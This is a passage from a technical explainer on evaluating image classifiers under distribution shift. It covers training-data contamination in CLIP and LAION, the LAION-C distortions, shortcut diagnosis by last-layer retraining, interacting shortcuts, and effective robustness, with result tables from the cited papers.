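A high score on cartoons doesn't show whether a web-trained model has learned what objects have in common across styles or has trained on many cartoons. An early sign of this problem came from ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a ResNeXt-101, a large convolutional network, had an error of 57.5% on it after ordinary ImageNet training. When the same design was first trained on about a billion Instagram pictures, labelled by hashtag, the error was 24.2%. (The paper calls this an improvement of 37.5%, but the difference is 33.3 points.) Pre-training on the larger ImageNet collection of 14 million images hardly helped, cutting a ResNet-50's error from 63.9% to 62.8%.

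Instagram users post many drawings, whereas ImageNet's collectors tried to keep them out. That probably explains much of the contrast, but the two comparisons also used different networks, and the Instagram set was about 70 times the size of the larger ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for the Instagram model without examining that model's training images.

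### Copies and close matches

Training data can contain copies of the test images. It can also contain different images in the same style, which is called domain contamination. For example, if a test includes a sketch of a poodle, a cropped version of that sketch in the training data is a copy, while another artist's sketch of a giraffe is domain contamination.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied copies and close matches. They used LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images that other researchers had used to train an open version of CLIP. They compared two images by passing both through a CLIP model and measuring how closely the resulting lists of numbers pointed in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum.

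About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had a near copy in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified up to 69% of the copied sketches correctly, but 35% of sketches whose closest match had a similarity of 0.38. The copies are too few to explain CLIP's overall score of 49.4%, since leaving them out of the test would lower it by only about 0.6 points.

The researchers then removed close matches as well. They deleted a web image x if, for any test image t, it was more similar to t than every ImageNet training image z was:

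s(t, x) > max_z s(t, z)

Suppose a test sketch of a poodle has a similarity of 0.6 to its closest ImageNet photograph. The rule deletes a web sketch of a poodle whose similarity to the test sketch is 0.8 but keeps a giraffe sketch whose similarity is 0.4, unless the giraffe is too close to another test image. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models trained from scratch on ImageNet combined with a half-size LAION without internal duplicates.

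| Close matches removed | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| To ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| To ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| To any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Removing the close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from the training data lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so CLIP still led by about 31 points.

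### Training CLIP without renditions

Several of the same researchers later studied style as a whole in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether fine texture remained. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest, using a threshold strict enough that 98% of the classifiers' choices on labelled validation images were correct.

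At least 16 million images in the half-size LAION, or 7.9%, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet's training images. The true share in LAION is probably much higher, because the strict classifiers left 64% of the images unsorted and about 26% of the hand-labelled images were renditions.

The researchers made two new training sets from the sorted images, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. They also cleaned the test sets, because about 5% of a sample from ImageNet-Sketch and 10% of a sample of DomainNet's paintings were natural images. The table gives the average accuracy of CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images, on the cleaned versions of five natural and seven rendition tests.

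| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The LAION-Natural model, trained without renditions, was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on random LAION images, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The ratio between the two models' accuracies on renditions stayed about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. The LAION-Natural model scored 17.8% on renditions alone, but 22.0% on the original test sets, where stray photographs made its weakness look smaller.

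Results were similar for effective robustness, which is the accuracy on a shifted test beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts. The LAION-Natural model matched other LAION models on unusual photographs, but on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch it was much closer to networks trained on ImageNet. The few renditions in ImageNet itself seem not to matter, since ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without them did about as well as ResNet-50s trained on random subsets of the same size.

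The researchers also varied the mix of natural images and renditions while keeping the total number of images fixed. The paper's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption gives it as between 1:1 and 3:1, so only an equal mix fits both. In another experiment, they added renditions to natural training sets of different sizes. Models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions, so natural images do help, though each one helps far less than a rendition does.

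### How the two CLIP studies fit together

The two experiments removed different images, although the later paper presents its result as a challenge to the earlier one. The 2023 filter deleted close matches to all six test sets, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues made clear at the time that they had not removed the whole domain. At least 6.4% of the remaining images, about 12 million, were still renditions, so CLIP could still learn how sketches in general depict things. CLIP can do without close matches, as the earlier result shows, but the later one shows that it still needs images in a similar style.

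Earlier work left open whether CLIP could learn to recognise a sketched dog from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* by training CLIP models on controlled mixtures of photographs and images in the DomainNet styles.

| Training images | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
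| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other classes in the test's answer list | 28.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of classes outside the answer list | 36.9% |
| The same, plus sketches of the tested classes | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helped the model classify sketches even when it had never trained on one, but it still scored 14 points below the model trained on sketches of the tested classes. Training on sketches of other classes helped only when those classes were not possible answers. Kempf and colleagues suggest that when they are possible answers, the model learns a shortcut and treats any sketch as one of the classes it has seen sketched.

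### Corruptions that are rare on the web

The same problem affects ImageNet-C, the standard corruption test, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions that a web-trained model is less likely to have seen. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as boat and dog, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The table compares the best person with the best of the models whose scores the paper lists in full.

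| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces tiles with other pictures of a similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts parts of the image sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short, bent lines | 55.3% | 58.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternating squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |
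| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with overlapping shapes | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Covers the image with small patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% |

Li and colleagues give three reasons to think that LAION-C's distortions are rarer in web data than ImageNet-C's. Searching LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions easily turned up images with similar corruptions. Models also did much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Finally, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's features. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

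None of this proves that the distortions are absent from the web, where people post photo mosaics and glitch art. Low accuracy on a distortion is also weak evidence by itself that the model wasn't trained on similar images, because the distortion may destroy the information needed to classify them. To check for this, the researchers trained a large vision transformer on distorted images. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 69.8% to 96.8% on glitched images. The distorted images therefore kept enough information to be classified, and much of the original loss in accuracy came from a lack of training on such images.

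The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and clearly beat them on the other three. Each person saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" is not the same individual throughout. Each person also saw only 300 images per distortion, so the margin of error on a person's score is up to six points. People had only 2.5 seconds to look at each image.

The lead on stickers and geometric shapes calls for more caution. These distortions hide between 62% and 93% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models take a shortcut by identifying some images from the visible background. Some of the best models had also learned to fill in hidden parts of images during training, so covered objects were not entirely new to them. But a ResNet-50 averaged only 19.9% over the six distortions, compared with 67.5% for the best model. Recent models have therefore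 also improved on distortions that are uncommon on the web.

### When familiar images are the remedy

When a model does poorly on a sub-population test, the intended remedy is often to train it on more images like those in the test. A developer whose model fails on kitchens in Burundi should collect more photographs of them. If the model then recognises other Burundian kitchens, the problem is at least partly solved, and it would be odd to dismiss the score as contaminated.

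Copies of the test photographs in the training data can still inflate a score. Before training models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs, Wang and colleagues removed duplicates of images used in more than 90 common tests. Different photographs from the same home can also inflate a score, so a developer who collects new training images should put all the photographs from each home in either the training set or the test set.

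A large number of images from a country doesn't guarantee variety. When Basu and colleagues compared countries in web datasets, the number of images from a country was only moderately correlated with how varied those images were. A thousand photographs of hotel kitchens in a capital city may barely help a classifier used in villages.

After a developer adds Burundian photographs to the training data, good results in Burundi don't show that the model will work in countries still missing from it. To test that, the developer needs to leave at least one whole country out of training, much as BREEDS leaves out whole breeds.

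### If the model works, does it matter why?

Someone choosing a classifier for a picture-book app might object that this check doesn't matter. If the model classifies 90% of cartoons correctly, its earlier training on cartoons is an advantage, and people also learn to understand drawings by looking at them.

The objection is sound when users' images resemble the test images and the test contains no copies. The score is then a fair estimate of accuracy in use, whatever the model was trained on. But it is misleading as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar styles in general, which it may need to do if the app's publisher adds a book illustrated in an unusual technique or a factory switches to a new kind of camera. In experiments by Kempf and colleagues, models trained on photographs and every other style still failed on DomainNet's doodles.

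Later training can also undo some of the benefit of web data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered its accuracy on datasets that differed more from ImageNet. A team that fine-tunes a web-trained model on its own photographs should therefore repeat the cartoon test afterwards instead of relying on the published score.

### How to check a model's training data

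1. List every source of training images, including those used before fine-tuning. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, points out that using a pre-trained model brings in its whole pre-training dataset. Include any artificial distortions that the developers applied during training.
2. Search for copies. Use an image encoder to find the closest training image to each test image, and look at the closest pairs by eye. Remove the copied images from the test and score the model again.
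3. Estimate how common the test's style is. Draw 1,000 random training images and sort them by hand, which should take an hour or two, since the LAION annotator sorted 750 to 1,000 an hour. If 80 are renditions, the share is 8%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. Finding none doesn't prove that there are none. The share could still be 0.3%, which is 1.2 million images in a collection of 400 million.
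4. For a test across countries, look for place names in the captions. On 5,000 web captions that Basu and colleagues had labelled by hand, their method had a precision of 91% and found 93% of the countries. Captions without a place name remain unknown.
5. Compare the model with one trained without the style, if one exists. The models trained on LAION-Natural serve this purpose for renditions.
6. State the finding next to the score. "73% on renditions, which make up at least 8% of the training images" is a claim about a familiar style. Only a model with little or no practice in a style can show how well it handles a new one.

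Many developers keep their training images secret, so outsiders can't search or sample them. Some indirect checks need only the model, but their results are easy to misread.

One check compares retraining only the last layer with fine-tuning the whole network. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) treats better results from last-layer retraining as a sign that the pre-training images resembled the test images. Fine-tuning can also do worse because it damages useful features, so a better last-layer result is only a warning sign.

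In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak, Saito and colleagues instead measured how closely, before fine-tuning, CLIP's representation of each image matched that of its correct label. After fine-tuning on other styles, accuracy was almost perfect on the images that matched best and close to zero on those that matched worst. They call the poorly matched images "out-of-pretraining", but a poor match doesn't establish that similar images were missing from CLIP's training data. CLIP classifies by the same kind of match, so a poor match may only mean that it learned the image badly.

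For models that produce text, an auditor can check whether a model assigns a higher probability to a test's questions in their published order than in a shuffled one. That would suggest that the model has memorised the file. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tried this on 12 combinations of model and test and got two positive results. One was a false alarm, because a comparison model showed the same pattern, and the pattern disappeared in both models when the questions were reordered. The likely cause was that the published file grouped questions by microscope slide. The check therefore needs comparison models, and it can't detect domain contamination.

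When the training data is secret, it is safest to assume that the model has seen every style and corruption common on the web, and to describe its score as accuracy on probably familiar images. Photographs and drawings made after the model's release can't have been in its training data, though their style may still be familiar. To test for unfamiliar styles or damage, a tester can commission drawings in an unusual medium or invent a new distortion, then check that people can still recognise the objects. LAION-C has been public since 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. The tester should keep any new images private and, before uploading them to a developer's service, find out whether the developer stores them.

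## Deciding whether a low score comes from a shortcut

A tester who has confirmed that the test images are new to the model still has to explain a low score. Researchers often blame a shortcut, a rule that uses a cue other than the intended one. The argument usually runs as follows:

1. The model does well on ordinary images but fails on the shifted ones.
2. The intended cue, such as the shape of a dog, is still present in the shifted images.
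3. People can classify the shifted images.
4. The model must therefore have relied on another cue.

The argument works for the network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position, because the experimenters moved the shapes without altering them. In real photographs, one feature rarely changes while the rest stay the same.

### How the argument can go wrong

An apparent model error may be a labelling error. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), annotators examined about 14,000 photographs from Dollar Street and disputed the label of 18.1% of them. A second group of annotators, from several continents, reviewed only the disputed images and rejected the original label about half the time. Roughly 9% of the photographs therefore have a label that a typical annotator would reject.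 Annotators from the region where a photograph was taken rejected labels about as often as outsiders did (49.1% and 46.8%), so local knowledge doesn't explain most of the disputes.

The intended cue may also be missing from the image. A sofa under a blanket in a dark room shows little of its outline or fabric. People might still name it correctly because it faces a television, so their success doesn't prove the cue is there. Geirhos and colleagues note that people also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings.

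Even if the first three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if a model that used the intended cue would have succeeded. Such a model could still fail if its training images varied too little. A network trained only on bloodhounds and Pekinese may rely entirely on body shape, which is the right kind of cue, but learn too narrow a rule and reject a papillon, a small dog with huge fringed ears.

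Unfamiliar image statistics can also disrupt every feature at once. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal signal x to (x − μ)/σ, using a mean μ and spread σ stored during training. If new photographs are much darker, for example, the stored values no longer fit and later layers receive signals on the wrong scale, which degrades both shape and texture features. Gustafson and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 did poorly on Dollar Street but improved when they recalculated μ and σ on the new photographs without changing any weights.

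Changing the suspected cue directly gives much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a failure alone. Geirhos and colleagues retell an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and their skill vanished once the experimenters controlled for odour.

### Retraining the last layer

Another approach is to ask whether a failing network already contains the information it needs. A classifier's earlier layers turn an image x into a list of features φ(x), and its last layer computes a score for each class k:

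s_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

Last-layer retraining keeps φ fixed and fits new weights w_k and b_k, usually on images where the shortcut doesn't work. If accuracy recovers, the features were good enough and the problem was in the old last-layer weights.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) refitted the last layer of classifiers for Waterbirds and for the CelebA task of recognising blond hair, using validation images with equal numbers from each group.

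| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

They also trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test but 94% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network trained on birds with grey backgrounds scored only slightly higher, at 95.5%. The first network had therefore kept good bird features even though it could have solved its training task using the background alone.

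These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so their bird features may have come from there. Results in *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) fit that explanation. Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with a second misleading cue, a watermark that usually appeared with one type of bird. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet had a worst-group accuracy of 66.5%, which rose to 95.7% after last-layer retraining. Another experiment trained a smaller ResNet from scratch to tell cats from dogs in tiny photographs with four added cues, such as a coloured border. Its worst-group accuracy was zero, and last-layer retraining raised it only to 19.0%. Retraining the whole network on images with the added cues randomised gave 71.3%, so the photographs contained usable information that the original features did not capture. However, the experiments also differ in ways other than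 pretraining, including the number of cues and the size of the images.

Pretraining isn't always necessary. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image, such as a car or truck, in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom half. When the digit in the top half agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a refitted last layer could separate the harder images almost as well as a network trained on them alone. When the digit always agreed, this still worked well if the bottom images were digits or clothes, but not if they were cars and trucks.

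Santurkar and colleagues applied the method to BREEDS, where entire subclasses are missing from training. They refitted the last layer of a ResNet-50 on labelled images of the new subclasses.

| Task | Familiar subclasses | Unseen subclasses | Unseen, after retraining the last layer | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5% | 62.5% | 79.3% | 58% |
| Entity-30 | 89.3% | 51.2% | 77.6% | 69% |
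| Living-17 | 92.4% | 58.2% | 86.0% | 81% |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1% | 41.8% | 76.6% | 75% |

The features largely carry over to new subclasses. Networks trained entirely on the new subclasses did better still, so the features learned from the old ones were not ideal. The gains are slightly overstated because the researchers picked the best of 13 learning rates by accuracy on the test images.

A recovery doesn't prove that the original network used a shortcut. The new last layer in Living-17 had training images of Great Pyrenees and papillons, and it could have learned a separate pattern for each and assigned both to "dog". In that case the problem was a lack of variety, and the retrained network would probably fail on a breed missing from the retraining, such as Dalmatians. A tester can check by leaving some of the new breeds out of the retraining and testing on those. A recovery also doesn't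 identify the misleading cue.

If accuracy stays low after last-layer retraining, the features may be inadequate, but too few images, bad labels or unreadable pictures could also prevent a recovery. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, and a few hundred photographs can't determine that many weights reliably. If retraining the whole network on the same images succeeds where last-layer retraining failed, as in Alavi's test with cats and dogs, the features were inadequate.

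Reweighting only partly reduces a network's reliance on texture. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, the repainted photographs, and its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81%. Refitting on stylised and ordinary images together raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to only 27.2%. (These scores are lower than the 36.1% given earlier for ResNet-50, probably because the model could choose from all 1,000 classes.) An ordinary network apparently has some unused shape information, but not enough to classify most drawings correctly.

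### Texture and errors in poorer homes

A dependence on texture could cause failures on both cartoons and household objects in poor countries, although the two problems seem unrelated. The annotations by Gustafson and colleagues are the best evidence for this. For each class, they picked three typical photographs, usually the ones that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with the most confidence. Annotators then marked how every other photograph differed from these, choosing from 16 factors such as pose, colour, texture and lighting.

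They marked a difference in texture for 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes, 4.2% from middle-income homes and 2.0% from high-income homes. Most other factors varied little with income. To link factors to mistakes, the researchers used an error ratio:

error ratio = [ P(factor | error) − P(factor) ] / P(factor)

If annotators marked texture on 10% of all photographs but on 17% of the misclassified ones, the ratio would be 0.7. A ratio of zero means that the factor is as common among misclassified photographs as among all photographs.

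A CLIP model's top-5 accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower for low-income homes than for high-income ones. In low-income homes, its errors were associated mainly with texture, occlusion (something hiding part of the object) and dark lighting. Texture had the highest ratio, 1.7, but this may be inflated if P(factor) covers photographs from all incomes, because texture differences are much more common in low-income homes. In high-income homes, errors were most associated with objects that looked small in the picture.

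An association with texture doesn't prove that texture caused the errors. A thatched roof differs from a tiled one in shape and construction as well as texture. Occlusion and darkness also remove shape information, so errors linked to them may not come from a shortcut.

The researchers then compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to rely less on texture. On low-income photographs marked for texture, top-5 accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3%. The gain was 3.0 points on marked photographs from Africa and 0.6 points on those from Asia. Across all photographs, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 33.0%.

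These gains are in the expected direction but small. There are at most about 390 marked low-income photographs, so the 4.1-point gain is at most 16 more correct answers. That would raise accuracy over all low-income photographs by only about 0.4 points. Marked photographs make up about a twentieth of the collection, so most of the overall gain must have come from photographs where annotators had not marked texture, and the new training may have just improved accuracy in general.

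BREEDS provides evidence that dependence on texture is a poor general explanation for failures on new sub-populations, though it may explain some errors in poorer homes. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on stylised images, its accuracy on the unseen subclasses of Living-17 fell from 58.2% to 44.0%. Accuracy on familiar subclasses fell too, from 92.0% to 79.2%, but accuracy on unseen subclasses fell proportionally more, from 63% of the familiar-subclass accuracy to 56%. Natural texture probably helps a network connect one kind of bear or butterfly with another.

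### Why networks prefer some cues

A network can rely on an easily extracted cue even when another cue predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape gave a clue to the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better.

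Their mathematical analysis gives a rule for the trade-off. Let a_i be the strength with which cue i appears in the input, and let μ_i measure how well it separates the two classes. Its predictivity is then ρ_i = Φ(μ_i), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A simple network with a nonlinear hidden layer is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 when

a_1 μ_1 > a_2 μ_2

A cue that is right 90% of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a μ of 1.04. The network therefore favors the weaker cue if it appears more than about 1.24 times as strongly. The analysis found no such bias in purely linear networks. The analysis relies on several approximations, and the effect shows up only in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the rule is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

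The same preference appears in more realistic images. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 relied on the background more than an ideal statistical classifier would. When Hermann and colleagues enlarged the birds, removed patches of the background or took away its colour, the network classified more birds correctly in unusual settings. Texture also covers much of an image and repeats across it, so, like the background, it is probably easy to extract. That would explain why networks can favour texture even if shape is at least as reliable.

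In practice, a shortcut's availability is hard to separate from how often it agrees with the label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rose as this agreement increased. When Waterbirds contained two shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect the one that the network learned later.

### When one shortcut hides another

Most tests change one cue at a time, which can badly understate how much a network depends on shortcuts. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a set of images in which a program pastes a car and another object onto a background. The network has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In training, the background and the extra object each match the type of car 95% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50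 loses when the background, the extra object or both don't match the car. Group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to the worst-performing group, used labels for the shortcuts named in the table.

| Training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
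| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With ordinary training, the drops in score from changing the object alone and the background alone add up to 26.5 points, but changing both together lowers the score by 69.2 points. When only one of the two is misleading, the network can often still classify the image correctly from the other. Training the network not to use the background shortcut more than doubles the drop caused by an unusual object.

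Alavi explains this with a simple linear model, which is right when the intended cue and the shortcuts that agree with the label are together stronger than the shortcuts that disagree. Suppose the intended cue has a strength of 2, the background 2 and a watermark 3. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and the model is right. Once training has removed the background's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the model gets the same image wrong. It doesn't depend on the watermark any more than before, but the background no longer offsets it. For images where both shortcuts mislead, the total rises from −3 to −1, so the worst case improves even though some groups get worse.

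Alavi's experiment with bird photographs followed this pattern. Removing the influence of the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Competition between cues can also reduce reliance on one of them. In *MiMu* (2025), networks trained with both background and watermark shortcuts depended less on the background than networks trained with the background shortcut alone.

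Reducing texture reliance may strengthen other shortcuts, but the evidence is thin. Li and colleagues found that many ImageNet training images of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but made it better at recognising cartons. In a version with a refitted last layer, the watermark raised carton accuracy by 30 points. When the refit included stylised images to reduce texture reliance, the watermark raised it by 36 points, which Li and colleagues count as a stronger watermark shortcut. But the difference is only three of the 50 carton images, and the watermark lowered accuracy over all classes by about the same amount with either refit (25.4 points without stylised images and 25.9 with them).

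### Diagnosing one failed test

Suppose a ResNet-50 recognises 90% of sofas in photographs from high-income homes but only 50% of 200 sofas from low-income homes. These numbers are invented.

1. **Check the labels.** People from the countries concerned review all 200 photographs without seeing the model's answers. They reject 20 labels, all on images the model got "wrong". That leaves 100 correct answers out of 180.
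2. **Check that the sofa is visible.** Other people see each sofa with the rest of the room cropped out. They can't identify ten of them, and the model had missed those too. The score is now 100 out of 170, or 59%.
3. **Check the image statistics.** The tester recalculates the batch normalisation statistics on unlabelled photographs from other low-income homes, and the model gets 110 right. It also helps to test pens, whose appearance barely varied with income in the annotations by Gustafson and colleagues. If accuracy on pens is much lower in poor homes too, the photography is probably part of the problem.
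4. **Retrain the last layer.** The tester uses labelled photographs from other low-income homes but leaves out several sofa designs. The model now gets 145 right and does about equally well on the designs left out. Its features are adequate for most of these sofas, and the retraining did not merely teach it a few new designs.
5. **Change the suspected cue.** Going back to the old last layer, the tester takes the 60 sofas still misclassified after step 3 and gives them a common upholstery texture without changing their outline. This corrects 24 of them. As a control, the tester swaps in a different unfamiliar fabric, which corrects four. The control matters because any large edit can change a prediction. In one of Alavi's experiments, a test with weaker controls wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 irrelevant edits.
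6. **Change cues together.** A familiar room in the background corrects six more sofas than its own control does, and changing both texture and room corrects 40 more. The tester should record changes in the model's scores as well as its answers, because overlapping shortcuts can hide each other. When Alavi gave a network eight shortcuts, counting changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, whereas measuring changes in the scores found all eight.

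Of the original 100 errors, 30 came from bad labels or unreadable pictures and 10 from image statistics. Texture and background together account for about 40, including about 20 from unfamiliar texture alone. The last 20 remain unexplained. Photographs of more sofa designs would show whether the training images had too little variety.

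## Checking whether an improvement on one test carries over to the others

A developer who traces errors to unfamiliar texture may retrain the model on repainted photographs and find that it classifies cartoons better. The new model won't necessarily classify sofas in poor homes better. Even the gain on cartoons may only reflect a general improvement, because a model that improves on ordinary photographs usually improves on shifted ones too. A fair comparison has to account for that general improvement.

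### Accuracy above the trend

Taori and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 78 networks with ordinary ImageNet training on a shifted test against their accuracy on the standard test. On Recht and colleagues' repeat of the ImageNet test set, the points lie almost exactly on a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller and others, is the usual reference for this pattern.

The line is fitted after converting each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. Effective robustness is the distance above the line:

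ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Taori and colleagues pair it with relative robustness, the plain gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the change:

τ(f′) = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

Results from Hendrycks and colleagues are enough for a worked example. Six of their networks had ordinary training and differ only in size and design. They score between 92.1% and 93.8% on photographs of the 200 classes in ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions, and between 36.1% and 42.5% on the renditions. A line fitted to the six gives

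logit(ImageNet-R) = 1.146 × logit(photographs) − 3.384

A ResNet-50 trained with two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, scores 92.0% on the photographs, which is a logit of 2.442. The line predicts a logit of −0.585 on ImageNet-R, or 35.8%. The network scores 46.8%, so its effective robustness is 11.0 points. Taori and colleagues report 11.2 using their own fit.

The table applies the same line to other versions of ResNet-50.

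| Change to ResNet-50 | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Gain (τ) | Above the trend (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 36.1% | – | 0.0 |
| Pretraining on the larger ImageNet | 93.0% | 37.2% | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| Speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 10.7 | 11.0 |
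| Adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | −4.7 | 20.8 |

AugMix and style transfer raise the ImageNet-R score by similar amounts, but AugMix also improves accuracy on photographs, and the trend accounts for most of its ImageNet-R gain. Small values of ρ mean little in this range because one point of accuracy on photographs corresponds to nearly four points on ImageNet-R. An error of half a point in accuracy on photographs therefore changes ρ by about two points.

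The adversarially trained network in the bottom row is furthest above the trend, yet it recognises fewer renditions than the plain ResNet-50, so ρ should never be reported alone. (Its ρ is also rough, because 74.9% lies far outside the range of the six networks used to fit the trend.) Taori and colleagues therefore require a useful change to have both ρ and τ above zero. One adversarially trained network in their collection, with extra layers for removing noise, met this requirement on ImageNet-R, with a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7.

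The trend isn't always a single straight line. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Fitting one line to all the networks would make some of them look robust or fragile only because the trend bends.

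More training images of the same kind don't lift a network above the trend line either. When Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set by factors of up to 32, accuracy fell on both the standard test and the repeat test set, but the networks stayed on the line. Some models trained on much larger collections rose above it, but others didn't, including a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images, whose ρ on the repeat test set was −0.23 points.

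### Augmentation on drawings, damage and French shopfronts

Hendrycks and colleagues compared several augmentation methods, which alter training images to add variety. Speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor close to one. Style transfer repaints photographs in the style of artworks. AugMix applies random combinations of simple operations, such as shifting the image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes each image through a network built to compress or sharpen pictures while disrupting that network's weights and signals, for example by setting some to zero.

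The table shows how ResNet-50 did with each. The ImageNet-C column gives the mean corruption error (mCE), and the other columns give error rates. Lower is better in every column.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shopfronts, North America | Shopfronts, France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 58.7% | 63.9% | 27.2% | 56.7% |
| Speckle noise | 68.3 | 56.9% | 62.1% | 28.5% | 57.4% |
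| Style transfer | 69.3 | 56.7% | 58.5% | 29.9% | 59.3% |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 54.4% | 58.9% | 26.6% | 55.4% |
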